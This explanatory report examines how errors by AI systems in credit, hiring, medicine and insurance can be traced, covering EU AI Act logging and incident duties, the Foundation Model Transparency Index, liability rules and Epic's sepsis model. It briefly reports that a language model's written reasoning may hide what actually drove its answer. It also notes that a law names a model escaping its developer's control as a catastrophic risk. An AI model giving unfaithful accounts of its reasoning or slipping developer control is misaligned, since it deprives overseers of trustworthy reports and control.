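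The EU's AI Act leaves open much of what an AI system must record. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works. For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, the records must include at least the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, and the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that it gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A bank therefore can't be sure whether it has to log an applicant's work history.

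The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial services law requires. Developers, which the Act calls "providers", must also keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. If the campsite worker spends a year looking for better-paid work before she discovers the mistake, a deployer that kept logs only for the minimum period would no longer have the logs from her case. Some organisations may also be unable to find logs they have kept. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have policies on keeping records, but often can't prove that these policies cover their AI systems or that anyone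 knows how to retrieve the logs.

Errors are harder to trace when several AI systems share a task. One might read an applicant's payslips, a second summarise her work history and a third recommend a decision. If the first skips a page, the third may recommend a refusal that is reasonable given the information it received, and someone checking only the log of the last step would blame the wrong system. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 13 people at a large technology company who both build and use such systems. One wanted logs showing the communication between systems step by step. Another thought developers needed this detail to isolate faults, while ordinary users needed a summary. The interviews do not show how often such logs help anyone find the source of an error.

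Even a complete log may not explain why a model made a mistake. A language model's written reasoning, if logged, may omit what influenced the answer, as Young found in tests with planted hints. To find the cause, the investigator may have to rerun the model, changing one input at a time. The developer therefore has to keep the exact version that made the decision, because an updated version may no longer make the error.

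### What the developer knew

Documentation can show whether the developer should have prevented an error recorded in the logs. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers the information they need to interpret the outputs. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, and the measures for human oversight. Where relevant, they must also explain how to collect, store and interpret the logs.

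Two duties that would help the campsite worker's bank are conditional. The developer must report the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate" and describe the system's ability to explain its output "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't guarantee the loan officer an explanation of each score.

Developers must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and keep it for ten years. According to a passage of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this documentation covers the system's capabilities and limits, its algorithms and data, and the methods of training, testing and risk management.

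If the scoring company's tests showed that the model misjudged 40% of seasonal workers and the company left this out of the instructions, the company would bear most of the responsibility. If it never tested the model on seasonal workers, a regulator could ask why. If the instructions warned the bank not to use the model for these workers and the bank used it anyway, the bank would be mainly at fault.

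This reasoning is harder to apply when the company has built its product on another company's model. Many AI products use a foundation model, which is a large, general-purpose model. The product's developer may know little about how that model was trained or where it tends to fail, and so can't pass this information on to a bank that uses the product.

### How much the largest developers disclose

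The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what the companies behind these models make public. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power behind a model, the model's own properties and risks, and its use and effects after release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies in the latest edition:

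| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The overall average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

Part of this fall may reflect a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed its indicators and raised the standard for several of them. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. But some companies also stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to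 30% in a year.

The gaps affect several steps in tracing an error. Six of the companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and structure. Companies also disclosed little about training data and how people use the models after release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model. A model can do well on questions that were in its training data, so without this information a bank can't tell how well a published accuracy figure will hold for new cases.

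The index measures public disclosure, so a high score doesn't mean a company's models make fewer errors or that anyone holds the company accountable for them. A low-scoring company may also give regulators information it doesn't publish. But the range of scores shows how optional disclosure is. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than on incentives across the industry.

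### When the European duties begin

The AI Act's rules on logs, instructions and deployers (Articles 12, 13 and 26) were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

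The rules cover a system already on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, so many older systems will stay outside them for longer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but private firms have no such deadline. A bank that starts using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep it for years without these duties, and would have a reason to put off improving it.

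### Reporting serious incidents

When an organisation reports an error to an outside body, that body can compare it with errors from elsewhere. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the developer of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the developer immediately, and then the authority.

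The developer must then investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause until it has told the authorities. This rule protects the evidence, since repairing the model immediately might make the error impossible to reproduce. The authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

The 2026 amendments kept August 2026 as the starting date of Article 73 but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, therefore gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the dates from which the reporting duty will apply.

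The authority would never learn of most wrongly refused loans in this way. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Refusals caused by a missing employment record don't clearly fit this definition unless they amount to unlawful discrimination. So the authority may never hear about the 80 complaints, even though they reveal a flaw that affects applicants at 40 banks.

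Bodies that enforce equality law can also request documentation under the amended Article 77, though they still need some reason to ask. They make the request to the authority that supervises AI systems, which can obtain the documentation from the developer or deployer if necessary.

### Outside audits

An auditor can test the scoring model without waiting for a complaint. She could create 10,000 pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant worked five full years or five summers. If the model counts five years of experience for the full years and zero for the summers, she has found the flaw before it harms another applicant.

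If she can only submit applications and read the scores, she can show that a flaw exists but may not discover why. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors also need to inspect the model's internal workings and the records of how its developers built and tested it. Such access creates a risk of leaks for the developer, but a confidentiality agreement can reduce it.

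The AI Act lets developers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance before sale instead of requiring an outside audit. But requiring audits may achieve little if companies can decide that the requirement doesn't apply to them. New York City requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools fall under it.

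### Suing the developer

A court can order a company to disclose information that it would never publish. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such orders easier to get for people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

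Suppose an AI-controlled lawnmower injures a child. The family can't tell whether the camera failed, the software mistook the child's foot for grass, or someone had switched off a safety feature. The directive lets them proceed as follows:

1. The family presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. It must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.
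3. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the mower was defective.
4. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but the technology is so complex that proof remains excessively difficult, the family has to show only that a defect was likely. The court then presumes one. It can presume in the same way that the defect caused the injury.
5. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence of its own.

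A court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. According to the directive's preamble, a product breaks such a rule if it lacks the logging functions the law requires. A developer that records too little could therefore make its own defence harder.

These rules reduce how much the victim has to find out. Every gap in the evidence would otherwise count against the family, but the rules make some gaps count against the manufacturer, which can fill them more easily. However, a victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable, while the AI Act only requires most deployers to keep logs for six months.

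The campsite worker can't claim under the directive because it doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. She may be able to claim compensation from the bank under EU data protection law, which requires personal data to be accurate, but that claim wouldn't necessarily involve the developer.

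### American laws on frontier developers

Several American states have imposed duties on the developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and may not punish employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

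New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article by the payments news site The Paypers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

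In Bovens's terms, these laws give developers a body to answer to and possible consequences, and Illinois also has someone check what they say. But the laws address severe risks, not individual decisions. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The danger must also come from specific causes, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. If a flawed scoring model wrongly refused 1,000 people at a cost of $2,000 each, the $2 million in damage would be far below the threshold and would not come from one of the specified causes.

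A developer could thus comply with all three laws even if no one could trace an unfair refusal to its model. The laws might help indirectly if developers use the same logs and procedures to investigate ordinary errors, but none of the laws requires this.

### Seeing a system and having power over it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) that people can see into a system and still have no power to change it. If a company continues a harmful practice after it is exposed, disclosure may only make the public more cynical. A company can also hide important facts among thousands of irrelevant pages. And since systems change, an accurate description may be wrong within months. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine how a system's software, staff, owners and users work together than examine the code alone.

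The evidence suggests that publicity alone does not sustain voluntary disclosure. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has published low scores for three years, yet the average is about where it began. Publicity may have had some effect, since the average rose sharply in 2024, when companies had a chance to submit new information. But the gain didn't last, and companies that stopped cooperating faced little penalty beyond lower scores.

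Their argument is much weaker when a court or regulator can demand the information. A manufacturer that withholds its lawnmower's logs risks losing the case. Here the power to demand information comes first and produces the transparency, which is the reverse of the order that advocates of disclosure usually assume. The presumption of a defect even lets a court award compensation when nobody finds out exactly what went wrong.

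If the family is compensated without anyone finding out what went wrong, however, the manufacturer might not learn how to prevent the next injury. So correcting a system's errors still requires information, even where making a developer pay no longer does. Transparency makes developers accountable only where a body has the duty to use the information and the power to act on it.

### Blaming the person who was told to check

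Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and act on it. A developer could exploit this by disclosing its system's weaknesses and telling users to verify every output. If the system then failed, the developer could say the user had all the information needed to prevent the harm.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a human operator with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the system's reputation. She calls this operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

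A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows that logs can trace an error well, but that this may do little to spread the blame. A test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct the crash in its 2019 report. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her previous movements each time it changed the classification, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

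The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her. They also blamed Uber for assessing safety risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little to counter the complacency that people develop when they monitor automation. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company with a crime, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

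The driver was partly to blame, since she could have seen the road by looking up. Users often have a much poorer chance of catching an error. Suppose a bank gives a loan officer 60 files in an eight-hour day and tells her to verify every score. If a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take ten hours, so she can't follow the instruction. She will look careless if the log records only her click on "approved". If it also records what the screen showed her and how many files she had that day, anyone reviewing it can see that the bank's instruction was unrealistic.

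The AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The European Commission's text doesn't mention time, but support could hardly be sufficient if it left no time for checking. Before blaming an officer, an investigator should therefore ask whether the officer could realistically have caught the error.

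The Product Liability Directive goes further in protecting victims. According to its preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Nor can a developer reduce what it owes an injured person because someone else also failed to prevent the harm. If a defective machine injures a factory visitor because the operator missed a warning light, the developer still owes the visitor full compensation. It can later ask the factory to share the cost under national law, but the visitor doesn't have to wait for them to settle this.

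## What makes the need pressing, and medicine as an example

Logs, audits, appeals and time to check outputs all cost money, so a hospital or a bank has to decide which of its AI systems need them most. The harm a system's errors can do is one consideration, but an organisation that considers nothing else will overlook systems whose errors nobody notices.

### Six tests

An organisation can ask six questions about any decision in which it uses AI:

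1. How much harm does one error do?
2. Can anyone undo the harm?
3. Does anyone find out about the error?
4. How many people does the same flaw affect?
5. Can the decision subject object?
6. Does the user have time to check the output?

Catching an error matters more when the harm is severe or hard to reverse. A bank that wrongly refuses the campsite worker a loan can lend her the money next month, but a hospital can't undo a death. The number of people affected also matters, because harm adds up when many organisations use the same flawed system.

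When errors come to light, the organisation also builds up a reliable record of how the system performs, and it can repair or drop the system even if nobody can explain its outputs. If errors stay hidden, the record makes the system look better than it is. Someone then has to look for them, which takes information about the system and its decisions. The person a decision is about can help, because she knows her own history and has good reason to look for a mistake, but only if she can object and knows that AI was involved.

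Who should get the information depends mostly on who has time to check the system. A loan officer with 20 seconds can't use even an excellent explanation, so people with more time have to examine the system before anyone relies on it.

An invented example shows how severity alone misleads. A hospital's dosing system recommends a tenfold overdose of a sedative twice a month, and each overdose does €200,000 of harm. Patients stop breathing, alarms go off, and within a month the hospital finds the cause. An employer's screening system wrongly rejects 50 good applicants a month, at a cost of €5,000 each in lost pay, and nobody notices for five years. The total harm is:

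**errors per month × harm per error × months until discovery**

For the dosing system this gives 2 × €200,000 × 1 = €400,000. For the screening system it gives 50 × €5,000 × 60 = €15 million, although each screening error does one-fortieth as much harm as a dosing error.

If a few fatal overdoses are worse than any number of lost jobs, as a critic might argue, the hospital has good reason to test its dosing system harder before using it. But the employer may still have more reason for transparency, because the hospital will hear about overdoses however opaque its system is, whereas the employer will learn about wrongly rejected applicants only if someone examines the hiring system and its decisions.

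The table applies the tests to typical decisions in six fields, though individual uses can differ a lot.

| Field | Harm of an error | Can anyone undo it? | Does it come to light? | People affected by one flaw | Power to object | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Up to death | Often not | Often, but the illness may hide it | One hospital's patients, or hundreds of hospitals' | Second opinion, if the patient has doubts | Minutes to days |
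| Credit | Lost or costlier loan | Mostly | Bad loans yes, wrong refusals rarely | All of a lender's applicants | Right to reasons | Hours to days |
| Courts | Lost liberty | Not time in jail | Wrong releases sometimes, wrong detentions rarely | All defendants in an area | Lawyer and appeal | Minutes to weeks |
| Public benefits | Lost income | Money yes, an eviction hardly | Mainly if claimants complain | A whole caseload at once | Appeal, often hard to use | Days to weeks |
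| Hiring | Lost job | Rarely | Almost never | Applicants to many employers | Very little | Days, but often seconds per application |
| Military targeting | Death | No | Rarely to outsiders | Targets and bystanders | None | Seconds to days |

No formula turns these answers into a score, but the case for transparency is strongest when errors are hard to discover and hard to object to, because little else would then lead anyone to correct them. By that standard, hiring needs transparency more than a ranking by severity would suggest.

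### Rejected applicants and military targets

Employers, like lenders, rarely learn about their wrong rejections. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its screening tools had rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. The timing suggested that no person had read his application, but it didn't reveal why he was rejected. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday, which denies that its tools discriminate, had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. The 2025 ruling did not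 decide whether the tools discriminate. Answering that question requires comparing outcomes across many applicants, and only Workday and the employers hold those records.

Military targeting does badly on nearly every test, and secrecy makes it hard to establish basic facts. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew that about 10% of the markings were wrong, and that some officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If both figures are right, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and a 20-second check could have caught few of those errors. The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described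 the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records, and the people on the list couldn't contest their inclusion. The EU's AI Act doesn't help, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. Realistically, bodies with access to secrets, such as military lawyers, parliamentary committees and courts, have to do the checking, both before and after an operation.

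### An alarm for sepsis

In medicine, the cases that AI misses are easier to find for some tasks than for others. A cancer that screening misses usually causes symptoms later, so the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial could count the missed cancers. Missed cases of sepsis are harder to identify because sepsis develops quickly and looks like other illnesses. When a patient dies of it, staff may never ask whether the software should have raised an alarm.

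Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic's documentation lists the model's accuracy as an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, so random guessing would give an AUC of 0.50.

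Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of only 0.63. With an alarm at a score of 6 or higher, the stays divided as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 88% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to many of the flagged patients who did have it. Only 183 of the 6,971 alerts, about one in 38, were for patients with sepsis who had not received timely treatment.

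Epic replied that the hospital's alarm level was low, suited to a team that wants to look at many patients, and that the researchers had ignored the tuning the model requires before use. The alarm level can't explain the poor AUC, which doesn't depend on it. Epic also denied that the model was secret, since its customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs, and customers could look up accuracy figures on an Epic website. This suggests that disclosure isn't enough, because hospitals had the formula, yet the weakness became public only when researchers compared the scores with patients' outcomes.

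In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's accuracy analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital can't interpret an accuracy figure without knowing what the developer counted as a correct answer.

Anyone relying on a diagnostic model also has to know whether its correct predictions came before doctors suspected the illness. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) reports that the sepsis model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. The list of inputs contained a clue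 to this problem, but only for a reader who asked which inputs would be available before a doctor suspected one.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. It combines many decision trees and is harder to read than the old formula. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. To compare them, the researchers set each alarm at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

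| Health system | AUC | Alarm level needed | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the outside test results broadly matched the developer's reported 0.83 to 0.86. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Some of the improvement may come from the local adjustment that all four systems made. Even so, hospitals got a better alarm from a less readable model, which supports the view that tested accuracy matters more than explanation.

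The same score meant different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's alarm level of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. Testing the model on local patients reveals this problem, which an explanation of one patient's score would not. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* had already reported that, across nine hospitals, the old model did worse where sepsis was more common and patients were sicker.

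The new version still raises many false alarms. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and in Michigan this left 30% of sepsis patients without a usable prediction before the illness began. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not test whether the alarms saved lives.

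The way researchers count scores also affects the result. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied two methods to the new version's scores from 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score separately. A developer could truthfully publish the higher figure, but the lower one is closer to a nurse's situation, because she sees the scores one at a time and doesn't know which will turn out to be the highest.

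Epic reported that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The Michigan results had been available for four years by then. Some of the organisations still using the old version may have tested it on their own patients and found that it worked, but Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally.

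### What makers of medical devices publish

Many medical AI systems count as devices, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorise them before sale. It publishes a summary of the evidence for each one, which a hospital can read before buying. In August 2026, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, reported what they had found in the summaries from 2021 to 2025. They collected 1,105, set aside 586 for lacking relevant evidence, and searched the other 519 for evidence on six principles. The last column gives the shares if the 586 count as well:

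| Principle | Examples of evidence | Share of 519 | Share of 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, handling of missing data | 57.6% | 27.1% |
| Universality | Tests at several institutions or on outside data | 33.5% | 15.7% |
| Usability | Feedback from clinicians, usability tests | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| Fairness | Results for different groups of patients | 25.0% | 11.8% |
| Traceability | Logs, records of data and model history | 8.3% | 3.9% |
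| Explainability | Highlighted regions of an image | 3.5% | 1.6% |

No summary covered all six principles, and 24.7% of the 519 covered none. That figure understates the problem. If the 586 summaries that the researchers set aside really lacked evidence on the principles, about 65% of all the summaries covered none.

A test missing from a summary may still have been done, because manufacturers also give the FDA evidence that it doesn't publish. The low figure for explanations is the least worrying gap, since explanations of this kind didn't protect the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment from a biased model. It is more worrying that roughly five in six summaries report no test on outside data or at several institutions, because the sepsis model's performance varied so much between hospitals. Reporting on fairness rose from 12.8% of the included summaries in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025,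 but reporting on usability fell from 36.2% to 16.2%, and Salih and colleagues found no significant overall improvement.

### American rules on clinical software

The FDA doesn't review all clinical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a program that advises doctors can fall outside the definition of a device if it meets several conditions, including that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Congress accepted transparency to the user as a partial substitute for a regulator's review. The experiments on explanations give little support for that substitution unless the doctor can check the basis as easily as someone can follow a line through a maze.

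A separate federal office, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies patient-record software. Since January 2025, the office has required certified products that offer a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alarm, to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they cover, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

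Both duties end on 28 December 2026. ONC abolished them in October in a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), meant to reduce the burden on developers. ONC had first proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). It ultimately removed only 14 but kept its plan to abolish the AI disclosures, as Pennic reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026).

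The office argued that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Its proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Most commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that a model card's main readers are the hospital's procurement, governance and safety teams.

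The critics have the stronger argument. A doctor on a night shift has no time to read 31 facts about an alarm, so her failure to open the model card is little evidence of its value to the people who choose the alarm and set its level. The history of Epic's model gives the office some support, because many customers had access to accuracy figures and evidently didn't test them. But to test them, a hospital had to know what Epic had counted as sepsis, and a model card can supply that kind of information.

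From 28 December, a hospital that wants these facts will have to demand them in its contract with the developer. A large university hospital can probably get them, but a small one has less bargaining power and may employ nobody who could evaluate them. Nonalgorithmic notes that many tools built into patient records also escape FDA review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule. It requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination by such tools, but doesn't make developers publish the tools' accuracy.

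### What staff and patients ask for

In six workshops, researchers at Geneva University Hospitals asked clinicians, patients, carers, students and other staff what they wanted to know about clinical AI (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, November 2026). Of the 29 people who answered the first questionnaire, 13 had never come across the idea of AI transparency, but 25 called it important or very important.

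Later, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, the least transparency they would need to accept each of five uses of AI. The uses were informing a patient through a public chatbot, informing a clinician, deciding who is seen first, diagnosis and treatment. The rating rose steadily from about 6.5 to more than 7.7 in that order, as AI came closer to deciding a patient's care. Perceived risk, however, was highest for deciding who is seen first.

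The rise fits the idea that higher stakes call for more transparency, but it is little more than one point, while individual answers to the same question typically spread over two to four points. Participants also wanted substantial transparency even for the chatbot. Only 27 people gave the final ratings, all volunteers at one hospital. They stated preferences, and nobody tested whether the information they asked for would help them catch an error.

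When participants sorted possible requirements, 84% called the right to request human review of an automated decision essential, compared with 68% each for the factors behind an output, documentation of the training data, and the model's confidence. They seem to have wanted someone who could correct a decision even more than they wanted an explanation of it. A 20-minute briefing on what explanation methods can and can't do changed the required ratings by no more than a quarter of a point. Participants also rejected a proposal to note the AI's involvement in a patient's prescription or care plan.

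### Reliability data instead of explanations

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that doctors mainly need to know how far they can rely on a particular piece of advice. They propose that systems show "reliability metadata" about both the system in general and the case at hand. Their examples are calibrated confidence scores, warnings that a patient is unlike those the system learned from, and relevant past cases.

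For a sepsis alarm, such a display might show a nurse in Michigan that about one in eight patients who reach this score develop sepsis. It might also show that the score is unreliable because the patient has had no blood count, and what happened to three similar patients. She could then decide whether to order a test or see another patient first. A list of the factors behind the score, such as a fast pulse and a high temperature, would mostly repeat what she can see at the bedside.

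The proposal fits the evidence from the sepsis model, where local error rates and known gaps mattered more than reasons. It also partly avoids the question of faithfulness, because a hospital can check a claimed error rate against its own records without knowing how the model works. But Cabitza and Parimbelli make their case in a letter, without an experiment, and earlier results suggest caution. Participants in Warren and colleagues' study used verdicts more often when they were marked as highly certain, even though certainty was unrelated to correctness. A developer's confidence figure would mislead a nurse in the same way if her hospital's patients differed from the developer's. Someone has to recalibrate the figures at each hospital, and again whenever the model or the patients change.

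Reliability data also doesn't answer every question a doctor may have. If a system recommends surgery with 90% confidence and the patient asks why he needs it, the percentage doesn't explain why. The doctor needs medical reasons of her own, and she may be able to give them from the scans and tests without knowing the system's reasons.

### Care that insurers refuse

AI also influences whether patients get treatment their doctors have recommended. Many American insurers require prior authorisation, meaning they pay for a treatment only if they have approved it in advance. A wrong refusal can leave someone in pain or without rehabilitation, and it comes to light mainly when a patient who is already ill appeals.

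The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, an algorithm UnitedHealth used in connection with care after a hospital stay. In November 2023, patients and relatives sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run form of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that patients who appealed overturned more than 90% of claim denials. UnitedHealth has said the tool helps plan care and does not decide coverage. A judge allowed parts of the case to proceed in February 2025, and in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over documents about the algorithm. Potter (2026) was still following the case in September, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

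Social media posts that month described nH Predict as an AI with a 90% error rate. Even if the allegation is true, it doesn't support that claim. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 claims, 100 patients appeal and 90 of them win. At least 90 denials were wrong, but the appeals don't show how many of the other 9,900 were. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among appealed denials may be much higher than the overall rate. Finding the overall rate would require reviewing a random sample of all the denials. Federal investigators did this for Medicare Advantage without needing to know how any insurer's software worked. They reported in 2022 that 13% of denied prior authorisation requests should have been approved, according to Kiowa County Press' *Medicare's new AI experiment sparks alarm among doctors, lawmakers*.

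In January 2026 the government extended AI-assisted prior authorisation to traditional Medicare through a pilot called WISeR, which covers 13 services in six states. Supporters point out that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services with little or no benefit. The companies that process the requests earn up to 20% of the savings when they refuse a request. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records in March. EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites officials as saying that the system initially approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after people reviewed the requests.

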